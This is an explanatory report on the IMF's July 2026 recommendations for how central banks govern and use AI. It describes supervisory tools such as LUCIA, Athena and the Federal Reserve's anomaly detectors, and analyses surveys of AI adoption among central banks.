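# The IMF's July 2026 recommendations on how central banks use and govern AI

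## What the IMF published in July 2026 and whom it addresses

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a Washington-based organisation of 191 countries that promotes monetary cooperation and financial stability. It lends to governments in financial trouble and gives a great deal of advice, much of it to central banks. A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets interest rates. In many countries it is also the supervisor, the authority that checks whether banks and other financial firms are sound and follow the rules. In others, a separate agency does this.

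On 23 July 2026 the IMF published a short blog article on what central banks and supervisors should do as artificial intelligence spreads through finance. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026), by Tobias Adrian, who runs the IMF's monetary and capital markets department, set three priorities. Authorities should strengthen the governance of AI in trading, lending and SupTech (supervisory technology, the software authorities use to supervise firms and markets). They should learn more about where firms use AI, which suppliers those firms depend on, and whether their trading strategies would all move together. They should also cooperate more closely across borders on cyber defence and on operational resilience, the ability to keep critical services running, or restore them quickly, when systems or suppliers fail.

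"AI" here covers two different technologies, machine learning and generative AI. Machine learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lenders have used it for years to score borrowers, and high-frequency traders rely on it heavily. Generative AI produces text, code or other content, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Investment firms now use it to read earnings calls and regulatory filings. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Adrian (2026) suggested that generative AI may change lending more than the older methods did, because it helps loan officers form a judgment and may eventually make the decision itself.

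### The reasoning

Adrian's argument starts with speed. In International Banker's *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?* (2026), he says that decisions that once took hours or weeks can now take seconds, so a shock can cross several markets before supervisors notice. Speed matters more when firms react in the same way. If ten lenders rent the same credit model instead of each building their own, a flaw in it affects all their loans on the same day, even though each lender looks well managed when a supervisor examines it alone. Similarly, Adrian thinks future flash crashes (sudden, steep falls in price) may come less from coding errors than from "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information". The cause may be hard to find afterwards, because even sophisticated firms struggle to explain why an AI-based strategy behaved as it did under stress. Most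 of this is still a forecast. In *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, the full text as reprinted by the New Zealand site interest.co.nz, Adrian calls AI's effect on trading so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive" and credits it with lower transaction costs and better fraud detection in normal times. The one observation he offers from IMF analysis is that some AI-based funds rebalance their holdings much faster than traditional ones. At Sintra, he said that only a full credit cycle will show how AI-driven lending holds up in a downturn.

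### The recommendations, sorted by role

A central bank both uses AI and oversees firms that use it. Adrian switches between these two roles without saying so. The recommendations are sorted by role below.

| The central bank as a user of AI | The central bank as overseer of firms |
|---|---|
| Govern SupTech properly, with explainability (people can get a true and usable account of why a model produced an output) and human oversight (a named person can question and overrule it) | Watch AI-driven trading strategies more closely and work out which ones would move together |
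| Let AI assist supervisors' judgment without replacing it | Make stress tests, which simulate how firms would fare in a crisis, reflect how fast AI systems act and how they affect each other |
| Spend on supervisory capacity and technical skill, with help from specialised outside institutions where necessary | Gather better data on which firms use AI, which models they depend on and what they hold, and get firms to be more open about their key models |
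| Invest in defensive AI against cyberattacks, within limits | Map AI suppliers across the whole system, set minimum resilience standards for the key ones, and plan for outages that hit many firms at once |
| | Avoid rules that steer every firm towards the same few approved suppliers |
| | Expect more of firms' cyber resilience, run system-wide exercises that include AI-enabled attacks, and share information on threats |

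The right-hand column is longer and much more concrete. A supervisor could start mapping suppliers next week by asking banks who runs their models. Adrian is much less clear about what would count as good governance of the supervisor's own tools, listing "robust governance, explainability requirements, and human oversight" in a single sentence without elaborating. The third priority, international cooperation, is the least detailed. Adrian points to work by the Group of Seven (a group of large, rich democracies) and to exercises in Japan, but proposes no new forum or timetable.

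Two of the entries could go in either column. Adrian wants supervisors to have the skills to assess complex AI systems, which would be equally useful for inspecting a bank's model and for buying one. Central banks need defensive AI for their own networks and will also want banks to have it. It is in the left column mainly because Adrian raises it after citing a survey in which most central banks were adopting, or planning to adopt, generative AI to detect and respond to cyber threats.

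Otherwise the advice on a central bank's own AI is about SupTech, such as the machine-learning tools that authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan use to search securities and derivatives data for anomalies. It does not cover setting interest rates or office work, so a central bank whose economists forecast inflation with machine learning, or whose staff draft memos with a chatbot, has to work out by analogy how Adrian's advice applies. Elsewhere, the IMF discusses AI and monetary policy in terms of AI's effects on the economy. According to *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？* (葛, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva told a conference on 3 December 2026 that AI investment is raising growth and inflation now, while its medium-term effect on productivity and prices remains uncertain. Georgieva advised planning for several scenarios and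 being ready to change course.

Press coverage has slightly blurred the two roles. Central Banking's *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times* reported Adrian as warning that central banks' AI policies are lagging, which readers could easily take to mean their in-house rules. But the sentence "Policies need to catch up" comes from the passage on trading and lending, and is followed by a list of things to monitor in firms and markets.

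### What weight the article carries

Adrian's recommendations in the article are not binding on central banks. The IMF's blog is a forum for staff and officials, and the IMF (2024) states in a standing disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF or its Executive Board, the body through which member countries run it. The advice is, however, backed by the IMF's regular dealings with its members, and Adrian names three channels through which the IMF can help countries act: surveillance, financial-sector assessments and capacity development.

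Surveillance is the IMF's routine monitoring of economies. Under its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, the IMF holds talks with each member, usually every year, called Article IV consultations after the relevant clause. APO's *International Monetary Fund* lists a typical example, the consultation with Australia that ended on 9 February 2026. The IMF also publishes global reports, and its *What We Do* explains that the country work and the global work inform each other. On AI, IMF staff can therefore ask a central bank during a yearly visit whether it knows which cloud companies its banks depend on.

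The Financial Sector Assessment Program is much more thorough. The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a set of questions and answers for national authorities, describes the procedure. Questionnaires go out at least two months ahead. A team of five or more then visits the country for about two weeks, or makes two such visits for a first assessment, and meets the central bank, supervisors, financial firms and trade associations. The team leaves a confidential memorandum with its findings and recommendations, and writes a report for the Executive Board. The country normally agrees to publish the report. In developing and emerging economies, the World Bank also takes part.

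Countries decide for themselves whether to carry out the recommendations, but later Article IV teams must tell the Board whether countries have done so. For example, SAMA (2026), the Saudi central bank, announced in July that the Board had noted progress on the recommendations of a 2024 assessment in its statement on that year's consultation. The progress included a countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up in good times. SAMA has reason to publicise praise, but the advice did come up again before the Board two years later.

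Assessments are voluntary for most countries, but compulsory every five or ten years for 47 jurisdictions with large or closely connected financial systems. (The IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP* puts 33 on the five-year cycle and 15 on the ten-year cycle, which makes 48. The Financial Stability Board's *Participation in the Financial Sector Assessment Program* puts 32 on the five-year cycle, which fits the total of 47.) The IMF can assess a country sooner if there is good reason, but a supervisor assessed in 2025 may not have another assessment until 2030, and by then the models its banks use will have changed many times. AI has also had little place on the agenda so far. In its outline of the 2025 round, the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* lists cyber risk for Canada, the euro area, France, India and Switzerland, but does not list AI as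 a topic for any of the eleven economies.

The IMF calls its training and technical help "capacity development." The IMF's *FSSF Annual Report FY2025* (2025) covers one example, a fund that has supported work on financial stability in poorer and fragile countries since 2017. Capacity development probably matters most for the skills entry in the table, since Adrian notes that the expertise SupTech requires is scarce, especially in emerging markets.

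The IMF relies on persuasion in all of this, and it knows that persuasion often falls short. It calls success "traction", meaning both constructive dialogue and actual influence on policy. According to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the IMF's country work is strong but rarely gets the recognition it deserves. The IMF scheduled a review of its surveillance for 2026, after criticism from its largest shareholder, the United States. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* lists AI among the emerging policy areas in which the IMF has to set priorities.

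### Adrian's other statements in 2026

In the spring before the July article, Adrian talked about AI mostly as a cyber threat. In April the American developer Anthropic had alarmed officials with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Adrian told governments to "stay at the frontier" of such threats at the launch of the IMF's half-yearly stability report that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). PYMNTS's *IMF Warns Governments to Keep Close Watch on AI Threats* quotes him more fully, including his call for "operational readiness to act when necessary". At the end of June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) published a longer staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*. They saw the main danger in how fast and how widely an attack can spread through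 technology that many firms share, more than in new kinds of attack. The July cyber recommendations largely summarize that paper.

On 1 July, three weeks before the article, Pinol reported in *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*, an interview for the news service MNI, that Adrian had also said policymakers should stay alert to the risks but avoid rules that consider only downside scenarios and stifle productivity gains. At Sintra the day before, Adrian had described the task as "not to slow innovation" but to accompany it with strong governance and effective supervision.

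This fits the July recommendations better than one might expect. Under most of them, authorities would gather information and prepare, through monitoring, mapping, testing and rehearsals. None would ban or cap a use of AI. The minimum standards for key suppliers come closest to a new burden on business, and the entry about approved suppliers is itself a warning about the harm clumsy regulation can do. Adrian doesn't mention the work firms would have to do to compile data on AI adoption, models and exposures. A supervisor that followed every recommendation in the right-hand column could therefore still end up with the kind of regime the interview warns against.

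The July article also leaves aside another AI risk that concerns the IMF, the chance that investors have paid too much for AI companies. A central bank could follow every recommendation in the article and still be exposed to this risk. At Sintra, Adrian judged that the boom did not so far look like a classic bubble, but he worried about technology firms borrowing to buy chips and data centres that may soon be obsolete. The concern had grown by October, when Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, named an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks to markets. They pointed to 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI firms fund one another, with about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt exchanged for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

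*The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks* (Jeffery, 2026), an interview published on 26 November, summarised Adrian's concerns as strained public finances, leverage, geopolitics, and vulnerabilities from AI and from tokenisation, which means recording assets as digital tokens that people can trade. Someone other than Adrian will probably follow up the July advice, because the IMF (2026) announced in September that Georgieva intends to appoint Isabel Schnabel, of the European Central Bank, to his post from 4 January 2027.

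## How central banks use AI to supervise banks and markets

Adrian's advice on SupTech applies to only some of the software in a central bank. Software is SupTech if a supervisory authority itself uses it to collect, check or analyse information about firms or markets it oversees, and does so in order to oversee them. This definition doesn't require AI, so a spreadsheet that flags late returns would qualify, although Adrian has in mind tools that run on machine learning or language models.

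### Where SupTech begins and ends

SupTech and RegTech differ in who uses them. Supervisors use SupTech, while firms buy or build RegTech to comply with the rules. In June the ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, which is attached to the central bank, held a conference where two firms presented their own RegTech tools against money laundering. BoursoBank, an online bank, runs one machine-learning model that discards irrelevant alerts and another that looks for risks the bank's older, rule-based system missed. Nickel, a payments firm, monitors transactions with machine learning and gives its investigators software that draws networks of customers. The ACPR's own tool, LUCIA, searches the same kind of payment records with some of the same techniques, but it is SupTech because inspectors use it to find out whether a bank's controls work. The ACPR (2024) describes LUCIA as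 a way to assess how well banks' anti-money-laundering models perform.

AI used for economic research or statistics is not SupTech, because its purpose is not supervision. In *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, Araujo, Bruno and colleagues sort central banks' uses into economic analysis, forecasting, statistics, and supervision and oversight. Several institutions on Adrian's list of SupTech users also appear in that paper for work that is not SupTech. The Bank of Japan and Hokkaido University track climate news with language models, the Bank of Canada uses AI to solve complex economic models, and Germany's Bundesbank has a tool that helps staff categorise documents.

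General office assistants are harder to separate from SupTech, because supervisors use them too. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists writing assistance, coding assistance and document summarisation as common uses, which US agencies don't have to report project by project. A tool owned by a supervision department isn't necessarily SupTech either. The Federal Reserve's supervision division has been developing software that classifies how its employees spend their working hours, which isn't SupTech because it provides no information about banks.

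If an examiner asks an ordinary chatbot to summarise a bank's filings and uses the summary to form a view of the bank, the chatbot is SupTech for that task because all three parts of the definition apply. This is true even though an inventory could reasonably list it as an office assistant used for document summarisation. When the same examiner asks it to polish an email, it is not SupTech. Classifying tools by use is awkward for anyone compiling a list of them, but it is still better than classifying by product, since a summary that leaves out a bad loan does the same damage whether it came from a purpose-built system or a general one. A central bank that classifies by product would put only the purpose-built system through its checks.

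A second borderline case is the SPOT indicator from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* describes how SPOT uses language models to read financial news and estimate how likely and how severe various triggers of financial instability are. The ECB uses the indicator to study markets, but its purpose is less clearly supervisory, because it appeared in a study in the ECB's half-yearly stability review and does not examine any particular bank. It is best called research until a supervisor acts on it, for example by asking banks about an exposure identified by the indicator.

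### How an anomaly detector works

Banks regularly send their supervisors tables of figures, called returns, on loans, deposits, capital and other items. An anomaly detector searches the returns for figures that look wrong or unusual.

It begins by turning the raw figures into features, which are quantities that one can compare over time or between banks. Total deposits say little about a bank on their own, but the percentage change since the last quarter does, as does the share of loans in arrears. Next comes a model of normal behaviour. The simplest one takes the average of a feature over the bank's past returns, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the feature usually varies. The score of a new value x is then

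z = (x − μ) / σ

If a bank's deposits normally grow by 1% a quarter with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the bank reports a fall of 7%, the score is (−7 − 1) / 2 = −4. With a threshold of 3, the software sends the figure to an analyst because the size of the score, 4, is above the threshold.

Choosing the threshold mostly means deciding how much staff time to spend checking flagged figures. If 4,000 banks each reported 50 such figures and the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would flag about 540 of the 200,000 figures every quarter even if nothing was wrong, while a threshold of 4 would flag about 13. Real financial data contain more extreme values than a bell curve, so the actual numbers would be higher. The stricter threshold avoids hundreds of unnecessary checks, but it also hides the small early movements that supervisors most want to see.

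More elaborate models use many features together. An isolation forest, which the ACPR has found French banks using on their own data, repeatedly splits the records at random and gives the highest scores to those that end up alone after few splits. It can catch a bank whose growth and profit margin are each unremarkable but rarely occur together. Every method relies on past data or other banks to define what is normal, so if every bank buys the same risky bonds, comparing them with their peers won't flag any of them.

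The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2024 describes two such tools. One predicts a range of percentiles for the figures a bank is about to report. An analyst then compares the range with the reported figures, and effectively sets the threshold for flagging one. The other tool suggests messages to firms about the quality of the data they have submitted, based on past messages about similar data. The stated purpose of both is better data. They help catch mistakes in banks' returns, which is useful but much more modest than spotting a bank in trouble.

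An alert doesn't show its cause, so someone has to investigate. The bank may have typed a figure in the wrong column or sold a subsidiary, or depositors may really be leaving. How much information to include in an alert is a design question with no obvious answer. BoursoBank, for instance, deliberately does not show its analysts which variables triggered an alert, so that they review the case without bias.

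### How a document tool works

Supervisors also have to read annual reports, prospectuses, board papers and old inspection letters. AI tools for this commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. *Efficacy of AI RAG tools for complex information extraction and data annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which Federal Reserve staff used to answer questions about large banks' public disclosures, such as a bank's exact exposure to a given sector.

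Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the documents into chunks of 2,000 characters. Each chunk overlaps the next by 200 characters, so a sentence on the boundary is less likely to get lost. A separate embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an analyst types a question, the software converts it to numbers too and picks the 20 chunks whose numbers are closest. The language model receives the question and those chunks, and drafts an answer.

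The language model receives only twenty chunks of text, which come to at most 40,000 characters, or about a dozen pages, while the documents for a single bank run to thousands of pages. Most of the tool's quality therefore depends on the search that selects those chunks. Users tend not to notice the search because the model's fluent answer comes after it.

The last step is to check the citations. Araujo and colleagues count traceability among the main advantages of this design, because the tool can cite the passages its answer came from. A person can then check whether those passages support the answer and cover the right year and the right part of the bank. This catches misreadings but not omissions. If a bank sets out a lending policy in one document and changes it in another, and the search finds only the first, the tool will give an outdated answer with an accurate citation. Analysts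 therefore also have to search for relevant material the tool missed.

Araujo and colleagues write that such a system draws only on the chosen documents. That is the intention, but a language model can still misstate a passage or fill a gap from its training, and they conclude that people often have to verify the answers. They also list the Federal Reserve project under bank supervision, though it was a trial on an economic research task, building a dataset for comparing banks. It is relevant here because examiners do much the same kind of reading.

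### Tools in use

The ACPR, the ECB and the Federal Reserve use the tools described below. Adrian names each of these institutions or its country, and the details come from the institutions themselves.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCIA (ACPR, France) | Customer files and payment records from the bank under inspection, plus public reference data | A map of customers grouped by risk, network graphs, individual cases to look into | On-site inspectors | Inspectors used it in a case that ended in a €1.5 million fine |
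| Athena (ECB) | Millions of articles, supervisory assessments and bank documents | Search results, translations, comparisons and, since an upgrade in 2025, summaries by language models | Bank supervisors | The ECB reports faster access to information and more consistent analysis, without figures |
| Navi (ECB) | Data on links between institutions | Network diagrams | Supervisors studying how trouble could spread | Same general statement as for Athena |
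| Regulatory data analysis (Federal Reserve) | Banks' regulatory returns | Predicted percentiles for each reporting bank | An analyst, who compares them with the reported values | None in the inventory |
| Anomaly detection (Federal Reserve) | Data that firms submit, and past messages about data quality | Suggested messages about data quality | Supervision staff | None in the inventory |
| Earnings-call search (Federal Reserve) | Public earnings calls and reports | Summaries and searchable sections | Supervision staff | None in the inventory |

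The ECB has the widest range of supervisory AI tools. The ECB (2023) also describes Heimdall, which since June 2022 has helped with "fit and proper" assessments of whether someone is suitable to run a bank. According to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*, the ECB's Elizabeth McCaul counted 14 applications and platforms with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national supervisors. The ECB has since added AI assistants for querying data and reviewing documents. The data assistants could be important because, as McCaul noted, supervisors needed some programming to use Agora, the ECB's central store of supervisory data.

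The Federal Reserve's list is candid about tools that didn't last. One model looked for banks whose returns resembled those of banks already on internal lists for novel activities. The inventory marks it as retired, without giving a reason. (Anyone looking for the inventory today should know that the Federal Reserve switched from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" on its pages in October 2026.)

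There is less evidence for Canada. NIPFP, an Indian public-finance institute, lists cleaning and verifying regulatory data among the Bank of Canada's uses of AI. That would be similar to the Federal Reserve's data checks, although a separate agency supervises Canada's banks.

LUCIA is the best documented of these tools, partly because a bank contested its use. The ACPR's *Lutte contre le blanchiment et le financement du terrorisme (LCB-FT)* (2025) describes the procedure. Several weeks before an inspection, the ACPR sends the bank a specification of the data it wants, which are supposed to be the same data the bank uses for its own monitoring. Inspectors check that the data are complete and sound. LUCIA then uses a neural network to place similar customers close together on a grid, called a Kohonen map, which makes unusual groups visible. Other parts of the software read text in the files,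 such as payment references, and draw graphs of who pays whom. The graphs help inspectors find patterns that no single account would reveal, such as chains of accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on within days. For crypto firms, LUCIA also takes in risk ratings of digital wallets from a blockchain-analysis tool.

The ACPR first used LUCIA in an on-site inspection at the Languedoc arm of Crédit Agricole, a regional bank with about a million customers, between June 2020 and January 2021. The bank handed over data on 750 million payments. It later argued that the ACPR had told it about the tool too late and that using such a tool was disproportionate. The ACPR's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions* (2022) rejected both complaints, holding that inspectors must act fairly but need not tell a bank about the characteristics of their software. However, the sanctions committee regretted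 that the prosecuting side's explanations did not allow it to understand precisely what LUCIA was for and how inspectors had used it.

It is therefore hard to say how much LUCIA contributed. Vedrenne reported in *France Fines Credit Agricole After Analyzing 750 Million Transactions Using AI* that the tool uncovered the bank's failings, but the decision does not go that far. The prosecuting side said that LUCIA played no part in selecting the samples behind the first complaint, about missing customer information. One of Vedrenne's examples is that the bank flagged individuals' cash deposits only above €14,000 a week, which an inspector could find by reading the bank's settings. Another of Vedrenne's examples better supports the tool's value. Some customers sent money abroad through transfer firms and crowdfunding sites in a way that suggested terrorist financing, and finding them among a million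 customers by hand would be very slow.

### Timeliness, coverage and depth

Adrian expects SupTech to make supervision more timely, widen its coverage and deepen its analysis, but he gives no measurements of these improvements.

Botti and colleagues provide the best data on speed. Three Federal Reserve analysts answered 30 questions about each of nine large European banks. For each question, they were randomly assigned either to work by hand or to accept the AI tool's first answer without opening the documents. At least two weeks later, they returned to the questions they had given to the tool, and this time they could ask it follow-up questions and look things up.

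Analysts took an average of 4.0 minutes to answer a question by hand and 1.2 minutes with AI, including follow-ups and checking. When analysts accepted the AI's first answer, Botti and colleagues report an average of 0.3 minutes and a speed-up of up to ten times, but that average cannot be right because the shortest time they recorded was 0.5 minutes. The three analysts' separate averages were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 minutes, so the true average is probably about 0.6 minutes and the speed-up closer to seven times. The headline saving of 268 hours, for a full set of 150 questions on 29 banks, is based on the same 0.3-minute average and leaves out time for checking. With checking, AI still saves 203 of the 290 hours.

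The quicker answers weren't worse. Botti and colleagues compared them with answers that an earlier research team had agreed on after several rounds of review. The analysts matched those answers 52.9% of the time when working by hand, 58.9% when they took the tool's first answer, and 65.9% when they could ask it follow-up questions. With roughly 160 answers in each group, the improvement to 58.9% could easily be due to chance. The improvement to 65.9% is harder to attribute to chance, although the analysts were seeing those questions again. Even in the best group, about a third of the answers differed from the agreed ones, so the tool saves time only on a first draft. Its language model dates from June 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

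The time saved also varied widely between people. The analyst who knew the subject best took 1.9 minutes by hand and 1.2 with the tool, including checking, while the slowest went from 5.5 minutes to 1.0. Three people timing themselves is weak evidence, but it would make sense if experienced examiners, whose time is scarcest, gained the least.

Faster reading doesn't necessarily make supervision faster. Botti and colleagues cite the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank as a reason officials need information quickly, and a few hours might have mattered there. Software could have saved only some of the time in the Languedoc case, where the inspection ended in January 2021, the inspectors signed their report that June, and the fine came in December 2022.

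No team of inspectors could read all 750 million payments. Florence Mercier-Baudrier, a former ACPR inspector, told Vedrenne that tools like LUCIA would let supervisors look back three years instead of the usual twelve months and pick more varied files. But a more useful measure than the number of records processed would be how many real failings the tool finds that a conventional inspection of the same bank would miss, and the Languedoc decision doesn't include that comparison. Mercier-Baudrier also expected a "boomerang effect", in which the sanctions committee would demand more proof from supervisors with such powerful tools. There is a hint of this in the decision. On one part of the first complaint, the committee noted that the case rested on 15 files, when the bank had about 12,000 high-risk customers, and that the prosecuting side had not clearly explained how it chose its samples.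 The committee accepted the individual failings but not that they proved a general weakness. A tool that covers every customer could answer that objection by giving a failure rate for all 12,000, provided the supervisor can explain how the tool works.

*Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026), a bulletin from the central-bank-owned Bank for International Settlements, describes a procedure that uses these models to compare bond prospectuses with capital rules and rank the differences for a supervisor to review. The prospectuses are for Additional Tier 1 bonds, which absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble. Whether investors have to bear those losses can depend on a few words in the prospectus. In documents from Credit Suisse and India's Yes Bank, the procedure found differences that later mattered in disputes over whether investors had to bear losses. The documents were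 anonymised, which makes it less likely that the models relied on training data about these famous cases.

This is closer to what Adrian seems to mean by depth than a faster search is, because the software picks out a legal problem that a busy reader could miss. However, the test covered two cases whose outcomes were already known. To use the procedure on new prospectuses, a supervisor would also need to know how many harmless differences it ranks just as highly.

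## How many central banks use AI, and what holds them back

The ACPR, the ECB and the Federal Reserve have unusually large resources for supervisors, so their tools are a poor guide to what a typical central bank has. Surveys cover far more institutions, but their headline figures for AI use range from about 20% to 89%.

The broadest survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026), which covers public authorities and 352 financial firms around the world. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey by the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum of central bank statisticians and economists whose secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) is by the SEACEN Centre, a research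 and training body for Asian central banks. NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025) covers a survey of reserve managers, the officials who invest a central bank's foreign-currency holdings. The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank, ran that survey.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Answers from October 2025 to January 2026 | 130 authorities, 60 of them central banks | 20% at an advanced stage of AI adoption, against 40% of firms |
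| Araujo and colleagues, for the Irving Fisher Committee | Answers from September to November 2024 | Central banks in 60 jurisdictions | 88% use generative AI |
| SEACEN Centre | Published January 2026 | 19 of the 33 institutions invited (58%) | 89% actively use AI tools |
| OMFIF, as reported by NDTV | Published 26 November 2025 | Reserve managers | Over 60% say AI does not yet support core operations |

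### Why the figures differ

Most of the spread comes from what counts as use. The Cambridge researchers asked authorities to place themselves at one of five stages. Ten of the 130 said they used AI very little or not at all, 52 were exploring it, 43 were running pilots, 23 were scaling it up, and 2 said it was transforming their organisation. Depending on where one draws the line, the same answers show that 19%, 52% or 92% of authorities use AI. (The published 20% is the sum of two rounded percentages.)

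The SEACEN Centre counted AI use very broadly. It asked "Is your institution actively using artificial intelligence (AI) tools?" and accepted pilots, proofs of concept and small applications in a single department. Its definition of AI included rule-based expert systems, which follow rules written by people. One central bank's only formal use was a coding assistant in the IT department, which is enough for a "yes". The answers also aren't entirely consistent. 17 institutions said they were actively using AI, but 18 ticked economic analysis and forecasting when asked about their AI use cases.

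In late 2024, 88% of the Irving Fisher Committee's respondents used generative AI. A year later, 52% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey were piloting it or had gone further. The gap almost certainly reflects differences in the surveys' wording and samples rather than central banks abandoning generative AI during 2025. The Cambridge figure leaves out authorities that were still exploring the technology, and more than half of the Cambridge sample were other bodies, such as securities and insurance regulators. The Cambridge sample also leans towards poorer countries, while almost half of the committee's respondents were European.

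OMFIF's question was stricter, because a central bank can let all its staff use a chatbot and still say that AI does not support its core operations. The survey's sample size is also unclear. NDTV mentions a working group of ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion, but a survey of ten banks could not yield the 93% reported for another question, so more institutions probably answered.

All these surveys rely on volunteers, who are likely to be keener on AI than those who don't reply. If none of the 14 institutions that didn't answer the SEACEN survey used AI, the share using it would be 52% instead of 89%. The Irving Fisher Committee's survey reached 60 jurisdictions, while the committee has 110 members (Irving Fisher Committee, 2026). The Cambridge researchers distributed their survey through partner networks and LinkedIn, so there is no fixed list of invited authorities from which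 to calculate a response rate. Surveys can also understate AI use, because managers may not know what their staff do. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which surveyed governments in 60 economies, found that adoption is often informal and warned of "shadow AI" that spreads faster than official guidance.

The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, a report to the G20 in October 2025, reprinted year-old results on budgets from the Irving Fisher Committee. More recently, in Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, central banks' economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. The Irving Fisher Committee returned to the subject on 28 October 2026 with *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), which notes that central banks have significant interest in AI because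 it could support many of their activities.

Despite these differences, the surveys broadly agree that most responding central banks have staff using generative AI, mainly for text, code and research, but that far fewer have built AI into supervision. In the Cambridge survey, the most common supervisory use was detecting market misconduct, but only 7 of the 74 authorities for which this was relevant had fully deployed AI for it. For checking banks' solvency and liquidity, the figure was 5 of 89. In Asia, 18 of the 19 institutions reported uses in economic analysis, but only 8 reported uses in supervision. Araujo and colleagues likewise found few concrete projects in bank supervision compared with the hopes for it.

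Most supervisors are still piloting or planning SupTech tools, so Adrian's advice is timely. It is much easier to insist on testing and documentation before inspectors depend on a tool.

### Skills, data and computing

The surveys support Adrian's point that expertise is scarce, above all in emerging markets, but they don't show that it is the main obstacle. In the Cambridge survey, nearly equal shares of authorities said their use of AI was constrained by a lack of training (48%), talent (47%), the availability and quality of data (46%), and technology and infrastructure (45%). S&P Global interviewed officials at six supervisory authorities between December 2025 and March 2026 and also found constraints in data, talent and infrastructure, as well as institutional bottlenecks.

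The SEACEN survey does not show how skills rank against other barriers, because its list of barriers had no separate entry for them. The most common barriers were risk management and cybersecurity (84%) and technical and data problems (79%). In a separate question about risks, 10 of the 19 institutions chose a lack of talent. In their written answers, central banks also described competition with private employers. Someone who can build an anomaly detector for a supervisor can also build a fraud detector for a bank, which can usually pay more. Supervisors also need people who understand both the model and the bank, and they are harder to find than people who understand only one.

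Araujo and colleagues found that central banks generally spent less than 5% of their budgets on AI in 2024, though almost half planned to spend at least 5% within three years. In the SEACEN survey, 5 institutions had no budget for AI and another 6 spent less than 5% of their digital budget on it. Even so, investment cost was the least commonly chosen barrier (47% of institutions). One respondent complained instead about procurement laws that delay the purchase of AI tools.

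Data problems can stop a project as completely as staff shortages can. Even the simplest anomaly detector needs a series of past returns from each bank, all using the same format and definitions. In the Cambridge report, World Bank staff draw on their work with authorities in emerging and developing economies to say that data are often fragmented or not in a usable format, and that authorities must also follow rules on privacy and on where data may be stored. Staff of the Inter-American Development Bank add that the supervisor must have the legal power to request more than ordinary accounts, for example data on credit and liquidity risk.

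Renting computers from a cloud company is often the cheapest way to run large models, but central banks worry about security and about keeping sensitive data under national control. In the Cambridge survey, 46% of authorities used no cloud services. Central banks can run models on their own machines instead, but then they need the hardware and the staff to maintain it. Many are also trying to fit AI into outdated systems.

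### Richer and poorer countries

In the Cambridge survey, 33% of the 51 authorities in high-income countries had reached one of the two advanced stages, compared with 10% of the 79 elsewhere. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 3% of authorities were scaling up AI, compared with 22% in other regions.

The gap between richer and poorer countries is smaller for firms, with 51% of those in high-income countries at an advanced stage and 32% of those elsewhere. An authority in a rich country was therefore about two-thirds as likely as a local firm to be at an advanced stage, while one in a poorer country was less than a third as likely. The headline finding that firms are twice as likely as authorities to be at an advanced stage averages these two differences.

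In the poorer group, 84% of authorities expected AI to be significant or transformative for their objectives by 2030, compared with 68% in the richer group, so lack of interest is not the reason. At the launch of the Cambridge report, the World Bank's Harish Natarajan said that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to embed AI, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). World Bank staff say attracting and keeping skilled people is especially difficult in Africa. This fits Adrian's claim about emerging markets, though the survey can't separate the effect of scarce skills from that of tight budgets and poor data, which tend to occur in the same places.

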